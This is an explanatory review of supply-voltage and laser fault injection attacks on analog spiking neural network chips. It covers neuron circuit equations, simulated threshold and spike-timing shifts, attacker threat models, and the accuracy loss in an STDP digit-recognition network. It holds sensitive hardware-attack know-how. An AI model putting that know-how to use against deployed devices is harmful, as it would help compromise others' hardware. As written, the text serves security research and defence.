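# Physical fault injection attacks on analog spiking neural network hardware

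## Analog spiking neurons and the attacker who controls their power

In a spiking neural network (SNN), neurons communicate through brief pulses, or spikes, over time. In an analog SNN chip, the voltage on a capacitor represents a neuron's state, and the neuron emits a spike when that voltage reaches a firing threshold. In some common designs, both the threshold and the size of the pulses that charge the capacitor depend on the chip's supply voltage (VDD). An attacker who can change VDD may therefore be able to make neurons fire too early or too late without altering the network's inputs or stored connections. This is a form of fault injection, in which an attacker deliberately disturbs a chip's physical operating conditions so that it computes wrongly.

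The direct literature is small, and most of it is two 2022 papers by a group led from Pennsylvania State University. In the conference paper, *Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks*, Nagarajan, Li and colleagues (2022) simulated two analog neuron circuits at raised and lowered supply voltages. They then applied the resulting changes to a software model of a network that recognises handwritten digits, and reported a worst-case accuracy loss of 85.65%. The longer journal paper by the same group, *Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures*, adds attacks that last for only part of the training period, and tests of the network's learning settings.

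### How a spiking neuron collects charge, leaks and fires

Engineers usually describe the neuron with the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) model. A capacitor collects the charge that arrives with each input spike, so its voltage, the membrane voltage, rises. Between spikes some of the charge leaks away and the voltage sinks back towards a resting level. When enough input arrives in a short enough time, the membrane voltage reaches the threshold, the neuron emits a spike of its own, and the voltage drops to a reset level. For a short refractory period afterwards the neuron does not respond to input. In circuit terms the climb towards the threshold obeys

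$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -g\,(V - V_{rest}) + I(t)$$

where $C$ is the capacitance, $V$ the membrane voltage, $g$ the conductance of the leak, $V_{rest}$ the resting level and $I(t)$ the input current. The journal paper uses the same equation after division by $g$: $\tau\,dv/dt = -v + v_{rest} + I$, with a time constant $\tau = C/g$ and the input expressed as a voltage. Firing and reset are a separate rule on top of the equation.

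One of the two neuron circuits in the papers has a 10 pF capacitor and a threshold of 0.5 V, and receives pulses of 200 nA that last 25 ns. Each pulse carries 5 fC of charge, which raises the capacitor's voltage by 0.5 mV. Without a leak, the neuron needs 1,000 pulses to fire, which takes 50 µs if the pulses are 25 ns apart. (Elsewhere the papers give a pulse rate of 40 MHz, which leaves no gap and halves the time.) With a threshold of 0.4 V, the neuron would need 800 pulses and 40 µs, a fifth less.

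A leak makes the timing more sensitive than this. Take, for illustration, a leak of 100 nS and a resting level of zero. The pulses supply 100 nA on average, so the voltage would level off at $V_\infty$ = 100 nA / 100 nS = 1 V if the neuron never fired, and it approaches that level with a time constant of 100 µs. It reaches a threshold $V_{th}$ after

$$t = \tau \,\ln\frac{V_\infty}{V_\infty - V_{th}}$$

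which gives 69 µs for a threshold of 0.5 V and 51 µs for 0.4 V. A 20% lower threshold now brings the spike forward by 26%, because the last part of the climb is the slowest. With a leak above 200 nS the voltage would level off below 0.5 V, and the same input would never make the neuron fire.

The time a neuron needs to reach its threshold under a given input is its time-to-spike. A change in it alters the network's output directly, and in a network that is still learning it can also alter the connections. The simulated network in both papers learns by spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a rule that changes the strength of a connection according to the relative timing of the two neurons' spikes. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the connection strengthens; in the reverse order it weakens. With $\Delta t$ as the receiving neuron's spike time minus the sending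 neuron's, the change in weight is

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} \eta_{post}\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau_t} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\ -\eta_{pre}\, e^{\Delta t/\tau_t} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0 \end{cases}$$

where the two $\eta$ are learning rates and $\tau_t$ sets how quickly the effect fades. (The journal paper prints the exponents with opposite signs, but its text describes the decay shown here.) With that paper's value of 20 ms for $\tau_t$, two spikes 20 ms apart change the weight by 37% as much as two nearly simultaneous ones. A fault that delays one neuron and not its partner therefore changes what the network learns, and the changed weight can outlast the fault.

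### Analog, mixed-signal and digital chips

Designers can represent this neuron's state with physical quantities in an analog circuit or with numbers in a digital one. *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes BrainScaleS-2, a mixed-signal research chip. Its 512 analog neuron circuits follow an extended form of the LIF equation in continuous time, while digital logic handles configuration and routes the spikes. Each synapse, the connection between two neurons, produces a current pulse. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), the pulse's charge collects on the target neuron's capacitor. This charge is current times duration, as in the worked example above.

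Other recent prototypes keep more of the computation analog. *Fully Integrated Memristive Spiking Neural Network with Analog Neurons* (2025) presents a fabricated 180 nm chip that combines analog neurons with memristors, devices whose resistance stores the strength of a connection. *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems* (2025) reports a fully analog neuron that runs from a 1.8 V supply and uses 40 to 200 pJ per spike. The review *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes digital designs as close to commercialisation and mixed-signal and analog designs as less mature. Supply attacks on analog neurons therefore mostly concern laboratory hardware for now.

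Intel's Loihi 2 is a current digital example. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) describes it as fully programmable and digital, and its experiments represent the membrane voltage as a fixed-point number. According to *Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025), a neuron's internal state can have up to 24 bits. The threshold is also a number. *Revealing the Secrets of Spiking Neural Networks* (Caetano Garaffa, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2021) explains that a neuron in IBM's TrueNorth or the first Loihi fires when its state exceeds a programmable value.

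A small supply change does not nudge a stored number up or down. What it can do is upset the circuits that process or hold the number. In clocked logic a register releases a bit on one tick of the clock, the bit passes through a block of gates, and the next register captures the result on the following tick. Zussa, Dutertre and colleagues (2013), in *Power supply glitch induced faults on FPGA*, give the condition for correct operation as

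$$T_{clk} > D_{clk2q} + D_{pMax} + T_{setup} - T_{skew}$$

The clock period on the left must exceed the sum of the register's own delay, the longest delay through the gates ($D_{pMax}$) and the time for which the input must be stable before the tick, minus a small correction for differences in when the clock signal arrives. A lower supply voltage slows the gates and lengthens $D_{pMax}$. The result is exactly right until the inequality fails, when the register may capture a wrong bit. Zussa and colleagues found that brief supply drops and shortened clock periods caused identical faults on a programmable chip running an encryption algorithm, which is good evidence that timing is the common cause.

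*Analysis of the fault injection mechanism*, a later paper by Zussa, Dutertre and colleagues (2014), reports that holding the supply voltage above its normal level sped up the gates and caused no faults in the encryption. Brief upward pulses did cause faults, but only because the chip's internal voltage oscillated after each edge of the pulse and dropped low enough to break the same timing condition.

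Memory is the other weak point of digital chips. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) reports measurements on a 14 nm accelerator whose on-chip memory had no failures down to a minimum voltage, below which the bit error rate rose exponentially. *ReSpawn* (2021) applies this kind of fault to the weight memories of digital SNN accelerators. Loihi 2 has asynchronous cores, so the inequality for clocked logic does not fully describe it, but its neuron states are still numbers and its errors would still be wrong bits.

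Any change in supply voltage changes an analog neuron's output, unless its designer has isolated the relevant voltages from the supply. In *Design and Performance Analysis of an Ultra-Low Power Integrate-and-Fire Neuron Circuit* (2024), raising the supply from 0.8 to 1.2 V shifted the neuron's threshold by about 200 mV, or half a millivolt per millivolt of supply. Both circuits in the Penn State-led papers also derive their thresholds from the supply.

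The effect of a shifted threshold depends on how hard the input drives the neuron. *Versatile CMOS Analog LIF Neuron for Memristor-Integrated Neuromorphic Circuits* (2024) compares thresholds of 1.8 V and 0.8 V, which the experimenters set directly. At an input of 10 µA, the lower threshold nearly doubled the firing rate, from 419 to 800 Hz. At 200 µA, it raised the rate only from 59 to 68 kHz, because the output pulse width and refractory period limit the maximum firing rate. The same supply change can therefore disturb weakly driven neurons much more than strongly driven ones.

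Analog neurons have long been criticized for this kind of sensitivity, but not everyone considers it a fatal flaw. *Reliability of Event Timing in Silicon Neurons* (2021) counts variation in manufacture, voltage and temperature among the biggest obstacles to large analog networks, yet argues that it need not be a problem. The paper reproduces in silicon neurons an experiment in which spike timing stays reliable despite variability. Its argument covers noise and natural variation, mainly in temperature. An attacker can cause larger shifts and push a whole layer of neurons in the same direction at once, so the result offers only limited reassurance against attacks.

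### Ways of disturbing the supply

*How Practical are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* (Breier and Hou, 2022) classes fault injection as an active physical attack and notes that many of its techniques come from failure analysis, the study of why chips break. Three techniques matter for analog SNNs. In the simplest, the attacker holds the supply voltage at a constant level above or below its nominal value for as long as they wish. A glitch is a brief disturbance, which in digital systems lets an attacker disrupt one step of a calculation without affecting the others. Laser fault injection uses a focused beam to free charge carriers in a small region of silicon, which disturbs the circuits there. According to Fox-IT's *An introduction to fault injection*, the laser is infrared and the chip package usually has to be opened.

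A held change and a glitch have considerably different effects on an integrating neuron. A held change affects every input pulse and every approach to the threshold. In the worked example above, a glitch as short as one pulse could alter the charge from only one pulse in a thousand. It could still trigger a spike if it pulled the threshold below the membrane voltage when the neuron was almost ready to fire. The two Penn State-led papers refer to glitches throughout, but their circuit results apply best to held changes, because they are reported as a function of the supply level, from 0.8 to 1.2 V around a nominal 1 V, and not of the length or shape of a disturbance.

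### Who the attacker is and what the attacker can reach

Supply attacks differ from three better-known threats to neural networks. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) surveys all three. An adversarial-input attack alters the images or spike trains that the network receives, but not the hardware. A bit-flip attack changes the connection weights in a chip's memory. A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit inserted during design or manufacture and later activated by a rare condition.

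Both papers share the threat model of Nagarajan and colleagues, in which the attacker wants the network to classify digits less accurately. The model covers outsiders with physical possession of the device or its power port and insiders with access to the power port or to a laser, but not remote attackers.

The papers then divide attackers by knowledge. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the network and controls only the external power supply of the whole system. A white-box attacker knows where on the chip to find the neuron layers or the current drivers, the circuits that deliver input spikes to neurons as pulses of current. The papers suggest that an attacker could find the layers from the layout and the drivers through invasive reverse engineering. "White box" normally implies more knowledge than this. Sorrentino and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge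 of the system, and a gray-box attacker as one who knows the hardware but not the model's parameters. The attacker in the Penn State-led papers needs a map of the chip but not the trained weights, and so is closer to a gray-box attacker.

The journal paper describes four cases. Two of them concern how the chip distributes power and involve power domains, which are parts of a chip whose circuits share one supply voltage.

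With separate power domains, the current drivers and the neurons have different supplies. According to the papers, this is possible where, for example, the neurons and drivers use ordinary transistors and the synapses use memristors. An attacker can then disturb either the input pulses or the neurons' thresholds without affecting the other, and researchers can study each effect alone.

When the drivers and neurons share a single power domain, which the papers call likely if the whole circuit uses ordinary transistors, a change in supply voltage affects both. Lowering the voltage weakens the input pulses, which delays firing, but also lowers the neurons' thresholds, which speeds it up. This setup suits a black-box attacker, who doesn't need to know the chip's layout. The attack assumes that a change in the external supply reaches the neurons, which an on-chip voltage regulator would hinder.

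The other two cases concern what the attacker does, and either can occur with separate or shared domains. In local power glitching, the attacker disturbs one spot inside a domain, for instance with a laser. The papers use this case to justify simulations in which only a fraction of a layer is faulty, arguing that a layer with thousands of neurons may spread over physically separate areas with arrays of synapses in between. For an attack to disturb only one of the two layers, they require either that each layer has its own domain or that the capacitance of the power rail keeps a local fault from spreading. A small laser spot fits an attack on part of a layer fairly well, but for an attack on every neuron of a layer at once, a separate supply to that layer seems more plausible.

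Only the journal paper covers timed power glitching, in which the attacker chooses when the disturbance begins and ends and can, for example, apply it during only part of the training period. The paper calls this a likely scenario for a black-box attacker, who may not know the network's internal state, yet it lists its own timed attack as white box. These statements are compatible because switching the supply at a chosen time takes no knowledge of the chip, whereas the simulated attack also targets particular layers.

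The timed case also requires the chip to be learning while the attacker has access to it. An outsider who obtains a device with fixed, pretrained weights can disturb its answers but not its training. An insider where the chip is trained, or the holder of a device that keeps learning in use, is in a stronger position because STDP can write the effect of a temporary voltage change into the weights.

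## What circuit simulations show about spikes and thresholds

How much an attacker can do by changing the supply voltage depends on how much a given change alters the input pulses and firing thresholds. Nagarajan and colleagues simulated this effect in three circuits: a current driver, an Axon Hillock neuron and a voltage-amplifier neuron. They used HSPICE, a commercial program that calculates circuit voltages and currents over time, with a published model of 65 nm transistors. They varied the supply of all three circuits from 0.8 to 1.2 V, 20% either side of normal, and fed the neurons the same 200 nA, 25 ns pulses as in the earlier worked example.

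The results describe an idealised chip. The papers report a single value for each supply level, with no range to account for variation between nominally identical transistors, and include no measurements on a fabricated circuit. However, the circuits are simple enough that basic arithmetic reproduces most of the figures and reveals small discrepancies.

### The current driver

The driver is a current mirror, a standard circuit that copies a current. A resistor connects the supply to a transistor, and a second transistor with the same gate voltage passes the same current on to the neuron. A third transistor acts as a switch. It conducts only while a voltage spike from another neuron arrives, so each incoming spike becomes a pulse of current with a height of

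$$I = \frac{V_{DD} - V_{GS}}{R}$$

where $V_{GS}$ is the voltage that the mirror's transistors need between gate and source to carry the current, and $R$ is the resistance.

The simulated pulses are 136 nA high at 0.8 V, 200 nA at 1 V and 264 nA at 1.2 V, a change of 32% in each direction. These points lie on a straight line that rises by 64 nA for every 0.2 V. For the equation to produce that line, $R$ must be about 3.1 MΩ and $V_{GS}$ about 0.375 V. (This treats $V_{GS}$ as constant, whereas in a real transistor it rises slightly with the current.)

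The equation also shows why a 20% change in supply voltage changes the current by 32%. $V_{GS}$ stays at 0.375 V, which leaves 0.625 V of the 1 V supply across the resistor, and 0.2 V is 32% of 0.625 V. A driver with less voltage across the resistor would be more sensitive. If $V_{GS}$ were 0.6 V, the same change in supply would change the current by 50%.

The pulses still last 25 ns, so the charge in each one changes in the same proportion, from 5 fC to 3.4 or 6.6 fC.

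### The Axon Hillock neuron

The Axon Hillock neuron, named after the part of a biological neuron where spikes begin, has an amplifier, two 1 pF capacitors and two reset transistors. The amplifier is two inverters in series. An inverter is a logic gate whose output is high when its input is low and low when its input is high, so the amplifier's output follows its input but switches sharply between 0 V and VDD.

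One capacitor joins the membrane to ground and the other, the feedback capacitor, joins it to the amplifier's output. The input current has to charge both. Li, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Bifurcation Analysis Framework of Spiking Neuron Models*, give an equation for this circuit that amounts to

$$(C_{mem} + C_{fb})\,\frac{dV_{mem}}{dt} = I_{in} - g\,V_{mem} + C_{fb}\,\frac{dV_{out}}{dt} - I_{reset}$$

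so the total capacitance here is 2 pF.

Between spikes, the output sits at 0 V, the reset current is off, and the input current, minus leakage, raises the membrane voltage almost linearly. When the membrane voltage reaches the first inverter's switching point, the output jumps from 0 V to VDD. The feedback capacitor couples this jump back to the membrane, raising its voltage by $V_{DD}\,C_{fb}/(C_{mem}+C_{fb})$, which is 0.5 V in this design. This positive feedback drives the amplifier further in the same direction, so a spike continues to completion once it has begun.

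The high output also turns on the reset transistor, while the other transistor in the reset path limits the reset current. If that current exceeds the input current, the membrane discharges until its voltage falls back to the switching point. The output then drops to 0 V, the feedback capacitor pulls the membrane down by the same 0.5 V, and the membrane starts charging again from near 0 V.

No part of this circuit holds a separate threshold voltage. The neuron fires where the first inverter happens to switch. An inverter contains one transistor that pulls its output up towards VDD and one that pulls it down towards ground, and it switches at the input voltage where the two balance. In the simplest textbook model of a transistor, that voltage is

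$$V_{sw} = \frac{V_n + r\,(V_{DD} - V_p)}{1 + r}$$

where $V_n$ and $V_p$ are the voltages needed to turn on the pull-down and pull-up transistors, and $r$ is the square root of the pull-up transistor's strength relative to the pull-down transistor's. With matched transistors the switching point is exactly half the supply. A higher VDD strengthens the pull-up transistor at any given input, so the input has to rise further before the pull-down transistor wins.

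The simulated threshold is 0.5 V at the normal supply voltage. It falls by 17.91%, to about 0.41 V, when the supply drops to 0.8 V, and rises by 16.76%, to about 0.58 V, when the supply increases to 1.2 V. The threshold therefore changes by 0.43 V per volt of supply, whereas matched transistors would give 0.5 V. A pull-down transistor somewhat stronger than the pull-up transistor would explain the difference.

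### The voltage-amplifier neuron

In the voltage-amplifier neuron, the designer sets the threshold as a separate voltage, $V_{thr}$, which a five-transistor amplifier compares with the membrane voltage. The earlier worked example used this neuron, with a 10 pF capacitor and a 0.5 V threshold. A transistor with 0.2 V on its gate provides the leak.

When the membrane voltage passes $V_{thr}$, the amplifier's output rises to VDD and switches two inverters in series. The first turns on a path that pulls the membrane up to VDD, which forms the spike. The second charges another capacitor, the 20 pF $C_k$. Once the voltage on $C_k$ is high enough, it turns on a reset transistor that pulls the membrane down to 0 V and holds it there for a refractory period, until $C_k$ discharges.

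In the original version of the circuit, Nagarajan and colleagues take $V_{thr}$ from a resistor divider, which consists of resistors in series between the supply and ground. The point between the resistors stays at half of VDD, so the threshold changes with the supply. It falls by 18.01% at 0.8 V and rises by 17.14% at 1.2 V. A designer could instead take $V_{thr}$ from a source that barely depends on the supply.

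An ideal divider's output would move by exactly 20% in both directions. The papers describe $V_{thr}$ as linear in VDD and do not explain the gap. An offset in the comparing amplifier is one possible cause.

Both neurons therefore have nearly the same weakness, but for different reasons. The Axon Hillock neuron's threshold depends on the supply voltage because an inverter sets it. The voltage-amplifier neuron's threshold depends on the supply only because the chosen reference voltage does, and the neuron would work the same way with a reference that stayed constant.

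### How far the spikes move in time

The papers use two sets of simulations to show how these changes affect when the neuron fires. One changes the height of the input pulses, as a disturbed driver would. The other keeps the pulses at 200 nA and changes the neuron's own supply. A negative figure in the table means the neuron fires sooner than normal.

| Neuron and disturbed part | Change in time-to-spike at 0.8 V | Change in time-to-spike at 1.2 V |
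|---|---|---|
| Axon Hillock, input pulses only | +53.7% | −24.7% |
| Axon Hillock, neuron's supply only | −17.91% | +16.76% |
| Voltage-amplifier, input pulses only | +14.5% | −6.7% |
| Voltage-amplifier, neuron's supply only | −17.05% | +23.53% |

A steady current $I$ charges a capacitance $C$ to a voltage $V$ in a time

$$t = \frac{C\,V}{I}$$

For the Axon Hillock neuron this is 2 pF × 0.5 V / 200 nA, or 5 µs, if the pulses are back to back, as the stated rate of 40 MHz implies. The neuron then needs 200 pulses to fire. It can fire at most about 200,000 times a second, so the test input corresponds to the combined output of about 200 such neurons firing at that rate.

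The time-to-spike should be proportional to the threshold, and in the simulations the two change by the same percentage, to the last digit. The time-to-spike should also be inversely proportional to the current, which predicts a delay of 47.1% at 136 nA and an advance of 24.2% at 264 nA. The simulated advance of 24.7% is close to the prediction, but the simulated delay of 53.7% is clearly longer.

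A constant leak would act in this direction because it takes a larger share of a weak input than of a strong one. A leak of about 17 nA would explain the extra delay at 136 nA. But it would also make the neuron about 26% faster at 264 nA, a larger speedup than in the simulation, so a constant leak cannot be the whole explanation.

(The papers label the input results with a supply voltage as well as a current, which leaves some doubt about whether the neuron's own supply changed too. The Axon Hillock figures settle this. If the threshold had fallen along with the input, the delay at 0.8 V would have been less than half as long.)

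The voltage-amplifier neuron departs much further from the rule. When its input weakens by 32%, it fires only 14.5% later, while the rule predicts 47%. The refractory period is probably responsible. The papers report these results as changes in the output spike rate, and the interval between two spikes includes the time for which $C_k$ holds the membrane at 0 V, which does not depend on the input. If charging took about 30% of the interval and the refractory period the rest, the rule would predict a delay of 14% and an advance of 7%, very close to the simulated results. A leak cannot be the cause, since it makes a neuron more sensitive to weak input.

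With that split, an 18% lower threshold would by itself shorten the interval by only about 5%, but the simulated reduction is 17.05%. Changing the neuron's supply also changes the refractory period, because $C_k$ charges towards VDD and so has further to fall at a higher supply before it releases the membrane. To match the simulations, the refractory period would have to grow by about 26% at 1.2 V and shrink by about 17% at 0.8 V. These values are plausible for such a circuit, but the papers do not report the two parts of the interval separately.

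If an attacker can reach only the current drivers, the effect depends heavily on the neuron design. Lowering the drivers' supply to 0.8 V increases the Axon Hillock neuron's time-to-spike by more than half and the voltage-amplifier neuron's by about a seventh.

### The height and width of the output spike

The supply voltage also changes the shape of a neuron's spikes. The last inverter of the Axon Hillock neuron connects the output to either the supply or ground, so the height of a spike equals VDD and changes from 0.8 to 1.2 V as the supply does. Its width depends on the feedback capacitor and the reset current.

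Both the width of a spike and the interval before the next one follow from the step of $V_{DD}\,C_{fb}/(C_{mem}+C_{fb})$ that the feedback capacitor adds to the membrane at the start of a spike and removes at the end. After a spike the input current has to make up that step, and during a spike the reset current has to remove it while the input current works against it. Without a leak, the two times are

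$$t_{low} = \frac{C_{fb}\,V_{DD}}{I_{in}}, \qquad t_{high} = \frac{C_{fb}\,V_{DD}}{I_{reset} - I_{in}}$$

where $t_{low}$ is the interspike interval, measured from the end of one spike to the start of the next, and $t_{high}$ is the width of the spike.

The threshold does not appear in either formula. Designers value the circuit partly for this reason, since its timing depends mostly on its capacitors, which are easier to match than transistors, so neighbouring neurons behave alike. Both formulas do include the supply voltage. At 0.8 V, the first spike after a rest comes 18% sooner because the threshold is lower, and each later interval is 20% shorter because the feedback step is smaller. Fixing the inverter's threshold but not the feedback step would therefore leave the firing rate dependent on the supply voltage.

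The papers do not give a value for the reset current, but if it were 1 µA, a spike would last 1.25 µs at the normal supply. With the same reset current, the spike would last 0.93 µs if the driver and neuron were both at 0.8 V, and 1.63 µs if both were at 1.2 V. A reset current with little margin over the driver current could cause a worse fault. If it were 250 nA, a driver at 1.2 V would supply more current than the reset path could remove, and the neuron's output would stay high. The simulations show no such failure, but they suggest that designers should check this margin.

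The circuit between two neurons determines whether a spike's height or width affects the second neuron. In the driver described above, an incoming spike only operates a switch, so its height has little effect if it turns the switch fully on. A wider spike keeps the switch on longer and so delivers current for longer, but the simulations don't capture this effect because every input pulse lasts 25 ns. With a memristor as the synapse, height would matter too. If the memristor behaves like an ordinary resistor, a spike that is 20% lower delivers 20% less current.

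### When the driver and the neuron share a supply

Neither paper reports a circuit simulation of a supply change that reaches the driver and the neuron together. A first-order estimate for the Axon Hillock neuron, which is arithmetic and not a published result, divides the change in threshold by the change in current:

$$\frac{t}{t_0} \approx \frac{0.82}{0.68} = 1.21 \;\text{ at } 0.8\ \text{V}, \qquad \frac{t}{t_0} \approx \frac{1.17}{1.32} = 0.89 \;\text{ at } 1.2\ \text{V}$$

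where $t_0$ is the normal time-to-spike. At 0.8 V the weaker input more than cancels the effect of the lower threshold, and the neuron fires about 21% late. At 1.2 V it fires about 11% early. Using the simulated effect of the input in place of the ideal one gives 1.26 and 0.88, so the direction of the change does not depend on the simplification.

The change in input current outweighs the change in threshold because the driver is more sensitive to VDD. Near the normal supply, a 1% change in VDD changes the current by 1.6% and the threshold by a little under 0.9%. If the driver's current were proportional to VDD, its change would nearly cancel the effect of the change in threshold.

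The same estimate gives the opposite result for the voltage-amplifier neuron, which would fire slightly early on a low shared supply and late on a high one because its input has so little influence on it. Multiplying the simulated figures for input and supply gives about 0.95 times the normal interval at 0.8 V and 1.15 times at 1.2 V. Treating the charging time and the refractory period separately gives almost the same result. An attacker who knows nothing about the chip therefore cannot predict whether lowering the voltage will speed its neurons up or slow them down.

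### Held changes and brief glitches

The circuit simulations cover only sustained changes, so they allow only a rough estimate of a brief glitch's effect, which depends on how long the neuron takes to charge.

Suppose a glitch lowers a shared supply to 0.8 V for 100 ns. The membrane of the Axon Hillock neuron needs 5 µs and 1 pC of charge to reach its threshold, and its voltage rises by 0.1 V per microsecond. During the glitch, the driver delivers 64 nA less than normal, so the membrane receives 6.4 fC less charge. That delays the spike by 32 ns, or 0.6%. Even cutting off the input for the full 100 ns would delay the spike by only 2%.

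The threshold drops from 0.5 V to about 0.41 V as soon as the neuron's supply voltage drops, which puts any neuron whose membrane is between those two voltages above its threshold. A neuron spends the last 0.9 µs of its climb in that range. If the neurons in a layer are at random points in their cycles, about a fifth of them would fire during the glitch, some nearly a microsecond early. The glitch has to last long enough for the inverters to switch and for the feedback capacitor to raise the membrane voltage. After that, the membrane is well above the normal threshold too, so the spike continues even if the supply recovers.

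An upward glitch of the same length has much less effect. It raises the threshold for 100 ns, which delays a neuron that was about to fire by at most 100 ns.

Repeated drops could therefore make a neuron fire slightly early, whereas a supply held at 0.8 V would make it fire about a fifth late. With one 100 ns drop every 0.9 µs, a drop would occur during the last part of every climb and bring the spike forward by about 0.45 µs on average, or 9%, while the driver would lose only about 4% of its charge. This assumes that the voltage inside the chip can fall and recover within the 100 ns. Capacitance on the supply lines would slow both changes, and in the voltage-amplifier neuron any capacitance at the resistor divider would also smooth out a short drop in $V_{thr}$.

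Whether a glitch counts as brief depends on how fast the neuron fires. Larsh, Siddique and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-Low-Power Spiking Neurons in 7 nm FinFET Technology*, simulated an Axon Hillock design and two other neurons with capacitors of 0.1 to 10 fF, hundreds of times smaller than those in the Penn State-led papers. Their Axon Hillock neuron reached firing rates of up to 3 GHz. At that rate, a 100 ns glitch spans 300 spikes, so it acts on the neuron as a sustained change.

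### Other analog neurons respond differently

The designs that Larsh and colleagues compared also suggest that a change in supply voltage can alter the pattern of spikes as well as their rate. They swept the supply from 0.1 to 0.9 V to find the best trade-off between speed and energy, not to study attacks. One of their circuits, based on the Morris-Lecar model of a biological neuron, can fire either at regular intervals or in bursts separated by pauses, depending on the input current and the supply voltage. In a network that reads information from the timing of spikes, a switch between these patterns could matter more than a modest change in rate.

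Lowering the supply voltage does not always shorten the time-to-spike, even when the input stays constant. *Reliability Analyses of Ultra-Low Voltage Analog Spiking Neurons*, by Brandsteert, Van Brandt and Flandre, reports simulations of a 65 nm Morris-Lecar-type neuron that normally runs at 200 mV. Its spikes also begin when the membrane reaches an inverter's switching point. As the supply fell below 200 mV, the spikes became smaller and further apart, and they lost their sharp rise until the waveform looked more like a sine wave. At very low voltages the spikes disappeared. Brandsteert and colleagues attribute the longer intervals mainly to the inverters, which become much slower at such low voltages. In the Penn State-led simulations, the inverters stay fast relative to the membrane's rise, so the lower threshold has the larger effect and the neuron spikes sooner.

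In the same study, Brandsteert and colleagues modeled the variation between transistors, which the Penn State-led papers leave out. They simulated 10,000 randomly varied copies of the neuron at each of three supply voltages, 130, 160 and 200 mV. At lower voltages, more copies produced weak spikes and the copies differed more from one another. In further simulations, they counted a neuron as failed if its spikes were smaller than the first inverter's switching voltage, and the share of failures rose quickly as the supply voltage dropped. Neurons with a weak input failed less often at the lowest voltages but more often at the higher ones.

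If this carries over to an attack, a low supply voltage would silence some neurons in a layer while others kept working, which a uniform shift in every threshold describes poorly. The effect is probably much weaker at 0.8 V than at 130 mV, because the transistors still switch firmly, but the published circuit results for the 1 V neurons include no figure for it.

The equations of Li and colleagues help explain why spiking can stop altogether. With equal capacitors, only half of any voltage change at the Axon Hillock amplifier's output reaches the membrane. The amplifier therefore needs a gain above two for a small change to grow into a spike, and somewhat more if there is a leak. Two inverters at 1 V would normally exceed this by a wide margin, but an inverter's gain falls when its supply is very low, and below some voltage the positive feedback can no longer sustain itself. An attacker who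 varies the supply between 0.8 and 1.2 V would mostly change when these neurons fire, though much deeper drops could stop them from firing.

Neurons built from other devices respond differently to voltage. *Spiking Rate and Latency Encoding with Resonant Tunnelling Diode Neuron Circuits* (2025) describes a neuron based on a diode whose current falls as the voltage rises within a certain range. When the bias voltage, the constant voltage that sets the circuit's operating point, is inside that range, the neuron fires without any input. Raising the bias increased the firing rate from 7 to 12.5 MHz but did not change the height of the spikes, unlike in the Axon Hillock circuit. When the bias is just below the range, the neuron fires only in response to a large enough input pulse, and the size required depends on the bias. An attacker who could shift this voltage might make a quiet neuron fire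 continuously.

In the journal paper, Nagarajan and colleagues argue that their attacks extend to three further kinds of neuron. In a memristor neuron, short voltage pulses raise the device's conductance to a critical value, and a reset pulse then lowers it again. A change in supply voltage would alter the height of both kinds of pulse, so the neuron could fire at the wrong time and reset improperly. In a ferroelectric neuron, each pulse reverses the polarisation of a few more tiny regions of the material, until the whole layer flips and the neuron fires. In a phase-change neuron, pulses gradually crystallise a glassy region until its conductance jumps. In both of these neurons, the speed of the change depends on the height of the pulses. The group bases these arguments on other researchers' device experiments and does not simulate the circuits, so the size of the effect for a 20% change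 in supply voltage remains unknown.

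## How simulated networks lose accuracy as more neurons are affected

A supply voltage 20% below normal lowers the threshold of either analog neuron by about 18%. To measure how such a change affects a network's accuracy, Nagarajan and colleagues used software to alter the parameters of some or all of the neurons in an existing digit-recognition network.

The accuracy loss depended far more on which neurons were faulty than on how many. A fault that lowered thresholds by 20% in all 100 neurons of one layer reduced the network's accuracy by 7.32%, while the same fault in all 100 neurons of the other layer reduced it by 84.52%.

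### The digit-recognition network

Diehl and Cook (2015) introduced the network in *Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity*. Hazan, Saunders and colleagues (2018) included a slightly simplified version in *BindsNET*, their software library for simulating spiking networks, and the Penn State-led group used this library for its experiments. (Both of the group's papers name the "Diehl and Cook" network but cite a different 2015 paper, on converting conventionally trained networks into spiking ones. The structure they describe is the one from the unsupervised paper.)

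The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9, each 28 by 28 pixels. The network has one input neuron per pixel, or 784 in all. Each produces random spikes at an average rate proportional to the brightness of its pixel. In Diehl and Cook's version, each of the brightest pixels produces an average of 63.75 spikes per second, or about 22 during the 350 ms each image is shown.

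Every input neuron connects to every neuron in the excitatory layer, and only these connections change during training. Through STDP, each excitatory neuron gradually comes to respond to one typical shape, such as a slanted 7 or a round 0.

Each excitatory neuron also connects to one partner in the inhibitory layer, which has the same number of neurons. When an excitatory neuron fires, its partner fires too, and the partner's spike suppresses every excitatory neuron except the one that triggered it. The first excitatory neuron to respond to an image therefore inhibits the others and adjusts its own connections towards that image. According to *C-SOM SNN* (2026), this competition causes only a few excitatory neurons to fire for each image, so different digits produce distinct patterns of activity.

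Diehl and Cook stress that the inhibition has to be balanced. If it is too weak, it has no effect, and if it is too strong, the first neuron to fire prevents all the others from firing.

The excitatory neurons also have an adaptive threshold. Each time one fires, its threshold rises slightly, and the increase fades very slowly. A neuron that fires too often becomes harder to trigger, which gives the others a chance to fire. Diehl and Cook describe this mechanism for the excitatory neurons only.

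The Penn State-led group used 100 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons. Its journal paper lists the main settings, in the millivolt scale that neuroscientists use for biological neurons:

| Setting | Excitatory layer | Inhibitory layer |
|---|---|---|
| Resting voltage | −65 mV | −60 mV |
| Reset voltage | −60 mV | −45 mV |
| Threshold value | −52 mV | −40 mV |
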